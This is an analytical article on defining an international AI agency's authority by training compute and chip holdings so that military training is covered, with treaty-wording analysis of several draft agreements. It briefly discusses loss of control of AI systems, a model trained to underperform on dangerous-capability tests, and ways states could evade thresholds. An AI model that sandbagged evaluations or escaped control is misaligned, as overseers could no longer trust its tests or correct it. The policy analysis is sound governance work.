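# Defining an international AI agency's authority by computing power, so that military training is covered

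## Why some proposals ignore whether AI training is civilian or military

An international AI agency is a proposed body through which states would jointly oversee the development of advanced artificial intelligence, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material. Its founding treaty would have to define what falls under its authority. Some proposals confine the agency to civilian AI. Others give it authority over any computation above a stated size, or any stock of specialised chips above a stated number, with no exception for armed forces or intelligence services. This is purpose-blind jurisdiction, meaning that the agency's authority depends on what someone does or holds, not on whether the aim is civilian or military. As of December 2026, researchers have published draft agreements of this kind, but no such treaty is in force. The nearest official text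 is a White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pact with six AI companies. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that it puts no legal duty on its signatories and does not regulate autonomous weapons.

### Training, chips and how to count them

A current AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how a program turns an input into an output. Developers set or change these numbers through a training run, a computation that adjusts them automatically using large amounts of data. They typically begin with one very large run on broad data, known as pre-training. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, calls the result a foundation model, a general base for many later tasks. Post-training is any further training, for instance to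 fit the model to legal work or logistics. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. Running a model takes much less computing power than creating it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) therefore concludes that many more firms and states can use an advanced model, once they have a copy, than can make one.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps it takes. Training runs have grown quickly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the later GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a developer must report a run, accept monitoring of it, or not carry it out.

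The calculations in AI training run on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of operations in parallel. Developers connect thousands of these chips with fast networking to form clusters, housed in data centres that use a great deal of power. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single H100, a chip made by the American company NVIDIA. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of that rate perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so a training run the size of GPT-4's would take them about five million seconds, or two months. That fits the definition in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes large-scale use of computing power, or "compute", as the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

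Chips also matter to treaty drafters because they are easier to trace than the other things a model needs, data and algorithms. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the think tank CFG, contrasts chips, which are physical objects, with data and algorithms, which people can copy at almost no cost.

### Two ways to bound an agency's authority

Trager and colleagues make the most developed case for limiting authority by purpose. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than individual firms or projects, for meeting shared oversight standards. Participating states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could also deny those states AI chips. The model comes partly from aviation, where a United Nations agency audits each country's safety oversight and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls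 short.

The scheme that Trager and colleagues propose applies only to civilian AI. They count every system as civilian except those built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Elsewhere in the report, they draw the line by the context in which the technology is used. Under both tests, a hospital's scheduling tool is civilian and a targeting program that a navy builds for itself is military. But a commercial model that a defence ministry rents is civilian under the first test and military under the second.

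An agency whose authority is defined by activity or equipment does not need to determine whether training is civilian or military. The fullest example is the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the "MIRI draft"). It would have a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Because these limits are measured in operations and chips, they would apply to military and civilian developers alike.

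A treaty can cover AI training regardless of its purpose without banning it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sketches a deal between Washington and Beijing in which each side declares in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Declared runs would go ahead under monitoring, and only undeclared ones would breach the agreement. Each government would get warning of what the other is building without accepting a cap on its own work. A critic of the MIRI draft's very low limits could therefore still accept that it covers both civilian and military training.

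In contrast to civilian-only proposals, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) advocates monitoring and limiting compute only in military AI, to avoid disturbing beneficial development elsewhere. It hypothesizes that the amount of compute tracks specific risks more closely in military applications than in AI generally. Such a regime would need to distinguish military from civilian AI just as much as a civilian-only one does, because a government could escape it by calling a project civilian.

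### The argument for ignoring purpose

The argument starts from the fact that AI models are general-purpose. Hickey, writing from OpenAI, says that a model trained to help with medical diagnosis could assist with battlefield triage, one that answers customers' questions could sort intelligence reports, and computing capacity set aside for climate modelling could run simulations for military planners. In 2024 much of this had yet to happen. By September 2026 the Pentagon was running commercial frontier models both on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and offered them tailored versions of ChatGPT,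 Grok and Gemini. Much of the work they might do with these models is personnel, logistics and contracting paperwork.

Neither test in the civilian proposal separates civilian from military AI well. Classifying models by who built them makes the models on classified networks civilian, because private companies trained them. If classification depends on the application instead, the same product is civilian in a law firm and military on a base, even when a clerk there uses it to fill in leave forms. There may also be no particular application to judge yet during the large pre-training run, which is when a compute threshold applies.

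Another reason is that military training may carry the same danger that the agency exists to prevent. Scher and colleagues worry most about loss of control, in which a highly capable system pursues goals its developers did not intend and cannot correct. They trace the problem to the way developers make models. Automated training sets hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, nobody can adjust those weights by hand to give the system a chosen goal, and today's models already misbehave in ways their makers tried to prevent. If this account is right, a defence laboratory that trains a model by the same method at the same scale takes the same risk as a company. Scher and colleagues accordingly want a halt to cover all relevant companies and governments. The military risk could even be greater. Trager and colleagues observe that competition between armed forces can be much more severe than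 competition between firms, and that states behind the technological frontier may have the strongest incentives to cut corners on safety.

Ignoring whether training is civilian or military suits an agency meant to prevent harms that arise from building a very capable system at all, such as loss of control, but the case for it is much weaker when the harms arise from selling a system to the public. Someone who doubts that loss of control is a serious prospect, and who wants an agency mainly to deal with biased software or online fraud, would lose rather little by exempting classified models.

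A project's civilian or military label is also easy to change. If a treaty exempts projects under the direct authority of a defence ministry, a government can keep a large training run away from inspectors by placing it under that ministry, without moving the chips, staff or data. A model trained as a commercial product can just as easily enter military service by contract. Vincent describes a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which wanted contract terms to keep its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused, insisting on availability for "all lawful purposes", and by September 2026 it had moved about 90% of the classified work to other suppliers' models. The dispute concerned a contract rather than a treaty, but it suggests that a state faces little delay or difficulty in putting a general model to military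 use.

Last, a rival cannot check intent. Hickey analyses this difficulty using two terms from the study of arms control. Distinguishability is how easily other states can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how broadly and deeply both sectors use it. Technologies that are hard to distinguish and widely integrated are the hardest to monitor. Hickey places foundation models in that group, but cautions that distinguishability varies and may change as the technology matures. An inspector who must certify that a cluster serves civilian ends has to learn what the finished model will be used for, which its owner may not have decided. An inspector enforcing a compute threshold has to establish how much training took place. That is also difficult, but it is a question about chips and electricity that already has an answer when the inspection takes place.

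Technical research on verification also tends to support covering both civilian and military training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats limits on military AI as one kind of rule among several and finds that checking compliance with any of them involves much of the same work, which is to establish which models, data and code an operator used and then run the relevant tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments play a major role in AI development and that the cheaters are well-resourced states. If so, an exemption for state projects would exempt the most likely violators.

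Hickey agrees that civilian and military uses of AI are hard to tell apart, but recommends making them easier to distinguish. The proposals in *The GPT Dilemma* include red lines for military competition, better information sharing and constraints on particular weapon platforms. Limits that apply regardless of purpose would make the distinction unnecessary, but only for controlling large training runs, so a government could reasonably want both approaches.

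### The case for starting with civilian AI

Trager and colleagues defend a military exemption on practical grounds. They call governance of military AI desirable and urgent, and say that states should pursue it in parallel, but they see no reason for civilian rules to wait for arms control, which is slow and often fails. Private firms lead the field. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, against roughly $3 billion from the United States government. All the leading states were already discussing domestic regulation, which international rules could build on. Experience with civilian monitoring could later inform military limits, and civilian standards would have some indirect effect on military systems before then, since armed forces rely heavily on civilian technology and supply chains.

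The dominance of private firms is a better argument than it may look. As long as companies train nearly all the largest models and defence ministries buy from them, an agency that classifies models by who builds them would oversee most of the large training runs whose models end up in military use. It would miss training by states and military post-training of models bought from outside. But the exemption would give governments a new reason to conduct large runs themselves, and Trager and colleagues say that private firms lead "at least for now".

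Armed forces' resistance to inspection is a harder obstacle, which their three reasons address only through the general slowness of arms control. According to Daley, the access that assures a rival of compliance can also reveal weaknesses for the rival to exploit in a later crisis. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. The negotiations did not produce a complete ban. The treaty that states signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that called for intrusive inspection. An advocate of civilian-first rules can fairly point out that states got a treaty by setting the hardest part aside, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for decades.

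Purpose-blind jurisdiction does not remove this obstacle. Under it, inspectors do not have to judge what a computation is for, but they or their instruments must enter the sites that governments least want outsiders to see. A civilian-only agency avoids those sites and is therefore easier to agree on. Which design is preferable depends a good deal on whether inspectors can measure computation at a military site without learning much else, and on whether the leading powers want restraint at all. Daley argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

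Ignoring purpose also burdens civilian research. CFG notes that several American universities have announced holdings of 100 to 300 H100s for academic research, and doubts that every such cluster is a security concern. All of them exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16. A rule that ignores purpose must either subject those laboratories to monitoring or set its limits high enough to exempt them.

### Weapons and battlefield use

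An agency with authority over large training runs and large stocks of chips would not be an arms-control body for AI weapons, because it could not regulate whether an army lets a drone choose its own targets or how much a commander relies on a model's advice. The software that steers a drone may come from a training run far below any threshold. A general staff that used a permitted model on monitored chips to plan an offensive would break no limit on training. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which also concern use and would be outside the agency's remit. States that want rules on these matters would have to negotiate them separately, and in those negotiations the purpose of a system would be the central issue.

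## Choosing the trigger: training computation, chip holdings or capability

An agency that disregards the purpose of AI training needs some other trigger for its authority. The trigger could be the amount of computation in a training run, the number of AI chips that someone holds, or what the finished model can do. Because the agency has to deal with armies as well as companies, drafters should ask of each option whether a developer can know before training that it will cross the threshold, whether an outsider can check, how much the check would reveal, and how easily a state could relabel or split the work to stay below the threshold.

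### Calculating the size of a training run

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain two ways to calculate training computation. One starts from the model:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers divide text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. For each token, the training software runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and multiplying these figures by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A detailed count that includes the extra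 work of processing long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the formula counts only those active parameters.

The other calculation starts from the hardware:

Training FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. It usually lies between 20% and 60%, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. A treaty drafter will often want to turn the formula round and ask how long a given stock of chips needs to reach a threshold:

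Time = threshold in FLOP ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Scher and colleagues support their limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities by calculating how long that many chips would take to reach the MIRI draft's thresholds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit precision and roughly twice that in 8-bit. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit precision, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

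The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the monitoring threshold in about a week, but would have to keep the machines on one job for two years to break the ban. Erben and colleagues say large runs usually last two to four months and doubt that any will last more than a year. That is a commercial norm, though, and a defence laboratory with no product to ship might wait longer. The chip limit gives much less protection against post-training, which the MIRI draft prohibits above 10²³ FLOP, because the same sixteen chips would reach that total in 73 days.

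Since the two formulas draw on different records, an inspector can check one against the other. Suppose a developer declares a run the size of Llama 3.1's on 16,384 H100s, the number Meta used. In 16-bit precision at 40% utilisation, that takes about 68 days. If the records show the cluster busy at the same rate for 120 days, it performed about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the developer has to explain what the undeclared ones were for. The check is fairly coarse. According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two when analysts have to guess some of the inputs. An outsider with partial information could therefore not tell a permitted run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP from a prohibited one of 1.2 × 10²⁴.

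### Timing, outside checks, secrets and evasion

Timing is a strong argument against using capability as the trigger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* why testing a system after training may be too late. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up around a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and there is no reliable way to verify that a state has deleted every copy.

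The size of a training run, by contrast, follows from its plan. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know it one to three weeks before the main run begins, and recommend that developers give notice once they have committed the hardware, three to four weeks before the run. Chip holdings give the earliest warning, because a state has to acquire chips before it can train on them.

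Of the three triggers, chip holdings are the easiest for an outsider to check directly, because chips can be counted. But a count does not show how the chips have been used, and a cluster that only runs finished models looks much like one that trains new ones. To check the size of a training run, the agency needs the operator's records or its own instruments, though rough estimates are possible without either. The research institute Epoch AI calculates training computation from published details or, where a developer discloses too little, infers it from the model's scores on standard tests, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. By about mid-2025 it had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that it could not rule out. A defence ministry publishes no test scores for a classified model, so the agency could not rely on this method at the sites where it has least access.

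Checking a model's capabilities requires access to the model, and governments that already distrust each other would have plenty of room to dispute the results. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that evaluators have no standard method, that small changes in the wording of a question can alter a score, and that it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks it.

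Testing capability would also show an evaluator what a rival's military model can do, which is probably what its owner most wants to hide. Estimating training computation with the hardware formula requires only the number of chips, their running time and their utilisation. The formula based on parameters requires the model's architecture and the size of its dataset, which developers guard more closely. This is one reason Erben and colleagues favour the hardware method. A register of chips would reveal nothing about code or data, although the computing capacity of a military site may itself be secret.

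These burdens come from measurement alone. Once a run exceeds the monitoring line, the MIRI draft also requires all the training code and supervised access to all the training data. An army could reasonably object to that even if it accepted an inspector counting operations.

Calling a project civilian or military would not help anyone evade any of the three triggers, but there are other ways to evade them. A state could pass off training as running a finished model or as weather simulation, so a training-compute threshold depends on verifying how chips are used. A developer could evade a capability trigger by training a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. Chip owners could stay under a holdings threshold by spreading their chips over many buildings. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by treating chips as one cluster if they share a site, have links faster than 25 gigabits a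 second between machines, or work together over a network. It also measures total computing capacity, because no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

Distributed training, which splits one training run across distant sites, is the hardest of these to deal with. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, or lowering the permitted number of chips, if the technique improves enough to make small separate clusters dangerous.

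On these tests, training computation and chip holdings are both better triggers than capability. A limit on training computation, measured in FLOP, defines the prohibited activity but is hard to enforce at a site the agency does not know about. A limit on chip holdings is easier to check by inspection, and it keeps unmonitored sites too slow to reach the FLOP limit in a practical time. The MIRI draft uses both limits for this reason.

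### What counts as an operation, and which operations count

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving of precision typically doubles the operations per second. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in 32-bit precision performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. A rule that counts a low-precision operation as less than a full operation therefore lets a developer train a more capable model in low precision for the same official total.

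*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, this excludes 16-bit training, the current industry standard. A more generous reading converts other formats by bit length, so that four 8-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation. The MIRI draft uses the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total in the format the developer used, whichever is higher.

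Both drafts prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but they count 8-bit operations differently. The MIRI draft counts them in full, so a run of 3 × 10²⁴ such operations would be three times the limit. The other draft converts them to 32-bit equivalents, so the same run would count as 7.5 × 10²³ and be legal.

Even lower precision is an awkward case. Some experimental networks replace most multiplications with much simpler operations, and Erben and colleagues estimate, based on energy use, that this could reduce the 6 in the training formula to an effective 0.16. A treaty that counts only floating-point operations might also miss training that uses integer arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the institute compiles its figures, reports integer operations instead for older models of this kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked,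 counted both integer and floating-point operations.

Drafters must also decide which computations count as part of a training run. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go by having it play against itself. The search that chose each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. A rule that counted only parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the computation used to train AlphaGo Zero.

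Erben and colleagues would count the search, because its results had little value outside that particular training process. They would leave out failed experiments and reusable synthetic data, which is material that one model produces for training others, though they acknowledge that a recital of the EU's AI Act says synthetic data should count. Leaving out synthetic data would be risky in a treaty with a low ceiling, because a state could use a large existing model to write the training material for a new small one and declare none of that computation.

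Combining models raises a similar problem. If a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and joins them into one, the total could be counted as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component by default. They concede that this could let a developer hide computation, but see no evidence yet that anyone does. Their default is reasonable for a market regulator, which can change its guidance when abuse appears. An arms-control agency has to expect states to look for such gaps, so it would do better to add up all the parts.

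Under the MIRI draft, developers might avoid the limits by splitting training into successive runs. The limits apply to "any training run", and the definitions do not specify whether successive runs on the same parameters are counted together. A developer could argue that ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each complied with the 10²³ limit, although they total 9 × 10²³. The EU's AI Act has safer wording because it refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation.

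### Where drafters put the lines

The times in this table assume sixteen H100s running in 8-bit precision at 50% utilisation. The last column compares each line with the training run for xAI's Grok 4 model, which Epoch AI listed in 2026 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Line (FLOP) | Effect | Time on 16 H100s | Grok 4's run as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Regulation begins (Miotti) | 18 hours | 500,000 |
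| 10²² | Approval and monitoring (MIRI draft) | 7.3 days | 50,000 |
| 10²³ | Post-training ban (MIRI draft) | 73 days | 5,000 |
| 10²⁴ | Training ban (both drafts) | 2 years | 500 |
| 10²⁵ | Reporting and risk management (EU AI Act) | 20 years | 50 |

Grok 4 may no longer be the largest training run. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. That figure doesn't give the number of operations, but 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation for three months would perform about 3 × 10²⁶, and Blackwell chips are considerably faster. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a fixed threshold set near the frontier soon falls behind it.

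MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the MIRI draft's three numbers. It starts from the fact that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take. "Scaling laws" relate training computation to a model's average error in predicting text, but they do not predict the level of error at which a system becomes able to automate AI research or escape control. They also assume fixed algorithms and data, while both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

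MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than was used for models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴), which it considered safe in 2025. A run at the limit would have cost around a million dollars. MIRI set the limit below those models partly because it imagines an agreement taking effect one or two years later, when better methods would make a run of that size more productive. Even so, MIRI calls the limit a gamble that nobody can train a superintelligence below it with the methods that exist when the agreement begins.

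The other two numbers were chosen for more practical reasons. The monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP is high enough that hobbyists and ordinary computer users should not cross it by accident, and models trained with that much computation have so far appeared harmless. The 10²³ FLOP limit addresses existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using such models but feasible to stop large modifications to them.

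Higher limits would be easier to monitor, since a run on 100,000 chips is much more conspicuous than one on 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight. That is a real drawback in dealing with armed forces, because lower limits require rivals to find and inspect smaller military computing sites and examine more modest projects. MIRI also admits that setting the limit too low would forgo a great deal of benefit.

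Miotti's text offers 10²¹ and 10²⁴ only as starting values and calls them "imperfect proxies". Under the EU's rules, a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is legal, but its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Erben and colleagues recommend raising this line to 10²⁶ so that regulators can concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models. A regulator with too few assessors can sensibly leave older models alone, but a model with a dangerous capability does not become safe when more advanced models overtake it. The EU's number is therefore a poor precedent for the level of a ban meant to prevent such a capability.

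### How better algorithms erode a fixed line

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation each year. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* annually, a capability that once took 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10²⁴ ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of 3 for *r*. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites broadly consistent research, in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training computation every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. Barnett, also a co-author of the MIRI draft, reports estimates from 3 to 60.

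| Annual reduction | FLOP needed after 1 year | After 3 years | Time until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 10²¹ | 2 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 years |

The unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s at first needs two years to do the work of a prohibited run. After three years of progress at the slow rate, it could do the same work in 27 days, and at the fast rate in about five minutes. The five-minute figure is an extrapolation, and three years of progress at a factor of 60 a year would be extraordinary, but even the slow rate would leave the original limit of little use within the term of most treaties. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. That is about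 two years' normal progress in a single step, and an agency might have little warning of the next one.

A regulator that wants to watch the leading models must keep raising its threshold as training runs grow, while an agency that wants to keep a particular capability out of reach must keep lowering it as that capability takes less computation to train. A drafter has to state which purpose the threshold serves. Otherwise, one party can cite technical progress as a reason to raise it and another can cite the same progress as a reason to lower it.

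Under Miotti's draft, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. With annual reviews, the computation needed for a given capability would fall between meetings by a factor of 3 at the slow rate and 60 at the fast one. Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU review its thresholds twice a year, which would reduce those factors to about 1.7 and 8.

The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China would each hold a veto on the Council. If either country had found a way to exploit the old threshold, it could restore that threshold by vetoing the change.

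*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* discusses an automatic alternative, which is to define the threshold in "effective compute", a measure that adjusts for efficiency much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A treaty might set a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at 2025 levels of efficiency, and the number of operations it permitted would fall as methods improved. But there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and a state whose training runs were near the limit would have good reason to dispute the calculation.

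Lowering the threshold would work only for a time, because the permitted number of unmonitored chips would have to fall with it. Eventually the agency would be trying to supervise consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider perhaps impossible and certainly undesirable. They therefore propose restricting research into more efficient training as well. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and a new technique in a monitored run would be evidence that someone had done prohibited research. States would check for secret programmes through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers, which would be easier because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some such restrictions.

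Research restrictions are the most objectionable part of the scheme, as their proponents partly concede, and the hardest to apply to armed forces. An algorithm has no power supply or cooling plant to detect. Barnett observes that a state that won't open its military data centres may also refuse to open its classified research programmes, and that monitoring human researchers will achieve much less if AI systems can do the research. A model trained before the treaty might do this research without further training.

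However, the measured rates of progress come from years when developers could experiment at ever larger scales. Erben and colleagues say that measuring the efficiency of algorithms at the frontier is already prohibitively expensive. A ban on large runs would probably slow progress somewhat, because developers couldn't test new methods at full scale, but nobody knows how much.

### Other objections to counting computation

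Even among models of the same period, computation is only a rough guide to capability. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main run can help a model as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 30. At the top of that range, a model just below the MIRI draft's ban could perform like an unimproved one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4 used. The article suggests leaving a safety margin by setting the threshold lower than the danger seems to require. That helps against improvements that regulators already know about, but it also covers many more harmless models.

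Some small specialised models can be dangerous but take too little computation to train for any workable FLOP limit to catch them. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it proposed tens of thousands within six hours, including known chemical agents. Biden's executive order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. But to apply it, inspectors must find out what the training data contain, and much of computation's appeal as a trigger at military sites is that they can check it without learning much about the work. An agency could leave these models to other agreements if it were concerned mainly with loss of control over general systems, but not if it promised protection against biological or chemical weapons.

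Developers can also get better results by letting a finished model work for longer on each problem, as current "reasoning" models do. A state might then train a model within the limit and make up the difference when running it. Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of such computation may require large clusters, which the agency would be monitoring anyway. This is plausible, but the agency would then have to examine what the models in a military data centre are doing, which could include live operations, rather than just confirm that the centre is only running existing models.

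Some supporters of compute thresholds would reject a ban based on them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* regards the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and considers thresholds far below the frontier unwarranted while smaller general models have not posed extreme risks. Much of the disagreement with MIRI is about how much harm a mistake would do. If crossing the threshold leads only to tests, a badly placed threshold wastes effort or misses a model that regulators can deal with later. MIRI's case for a ban with a low threshold depends on the claim that some mistakes would be irreversible. A government that doubts this might prefer a duty to declare large training runs, as in the deal Daley sketches, with the threshold at 10²⁶.

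Most schemes keep some test of capability as a backstop. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if it is as capable as models above that threshold. Miotti's draft prohibits human-level AI however little computation it takes. Under the MIRI draft, the agency can obtain copies of a model during a monitored training run and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

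A capability trigger works best where the agency already has access or the developer sells its model to the public. The Commission can examine a surprisingly capable product because companies put it on the market. Under the MIRI draft, an army that trained an equally capable model with less than 10²² FLOP would not have to tell anyone, so the agency would have no model to test.

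## Wording the scope so that no purpose is exempt

A limit on training computation binds armed forces only if they fall within the treaty's scope clause, which sets out the actors and activities that the rules cover. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), lawyers start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. They turn to the drafting history mainly to confirm that meaning or resolve a doubt. A government that wants to keep a defence project out of a treaty will therefore look for a word that appears in one article but not another, or argue that the project has nothing to do with the treaty's aim.

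Six published proposals would control AI training by its size. Miotti wrote a complete treaty in November 2023 and took some of its principles from the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, Tolga Bilge's blueprint from the same year. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes caps on computation in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals, including Bilge's, and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty". The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the "book draft"). The MIRI draft of November 2025 shares much of the book draft's wording, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 restates the MIRI draft with the same scope.

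The book draft describes its writers as "not well-versed in international law", and Scher and colleagues offer the MIRI draft as an illustration for negotiators to revise. A few words would close most of the gaps below.

| Text | Does it cover military training? | Who has the duty | Exceptions above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Yes, by name in the ban, but not in the lower tier | Each state must prohibit it | None for states; the agency may study very powerful systems |
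| Bilge's blueprint | By implication, since its limits are amounts of computation | Participating states | One joint laboratory |
| Aguirre | By implication, since the caps apply to "any AI model output" | Jurisdictions that host AI systems | None by purpose |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Yes, by name, but only "ideally" | Participating states | None, even for an international institute |
| Book draft | By implication | Each state, for itself and every entity in its jurisdiction | Activities that the agency considers safe |
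| MIRI draft | By implication, and the commentary mentions armed forces | Each state, for itself and every entity in its jurisdiction | Activities that the agency considers safe |

### Naming military development

Of the three complete treaty texts, only Miotti's mentions military training in its main ban. Under Article II(1), each state undertakes to prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the limit. Because the ban covers both, nobody has to decide whether a project is civilian or military, which would be hard for a commercial model that a defence ministry rents.

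Because that clause bans possession and use, it would apply to models that already exist, and the draft makes no exception for them. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 both took more than ten times the permitted computation to train, so armed forces would have to give up models of that size as well as stop training new ones. The MIRI draft, by contrast, limits training and post-training but lets existing models stay in use. For a government whose forces already rely on commercial models, the ban on existing models may be a bigger obstacle than the word "military".

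Miotti does not specify "civilian" and "military" consistently. Between the lower threshold and the ban, "any entity" that develops or uses a system must show that it follows appropriate safeguards, with no mention of civilian or military work. The duty to report large concentrations of hardware does not mention it either. Article VIII requires states to report evidence of dangerous development, but the only developers it requires to share such evidence are "civilian artificial intelligence developers". Under the legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, naming one thing implies leaving out another. A defence ministry could therefore argue that the treaty covers military work only where it says so, and that the ministry may train systems below the ban without showing safeguards and need not report its hardware.

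The treaty is better read as covering the ministry. "Any entity" includes a ministry in ordinary English, and Article V aims at detecting "undeclared or secret facilities", which would make little sense if military sites were exempt. But the ministry's argument is plausible enough to delay an inspection for months. A sentence at the start of the treaty applying every article to both civilian and military work would remove that argument.

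The verb "prohibit" creates another loophole. States undertake "to prohibit" military development, whereas in Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Scher and colleagues quote, the nuclear powers undertake "not to transfer" their weapons. A government could order its forces not to train large models and, if someone discovered a secret run, cite that order as proof that it had complied. Adding "and not to conduct" would remove that defence.

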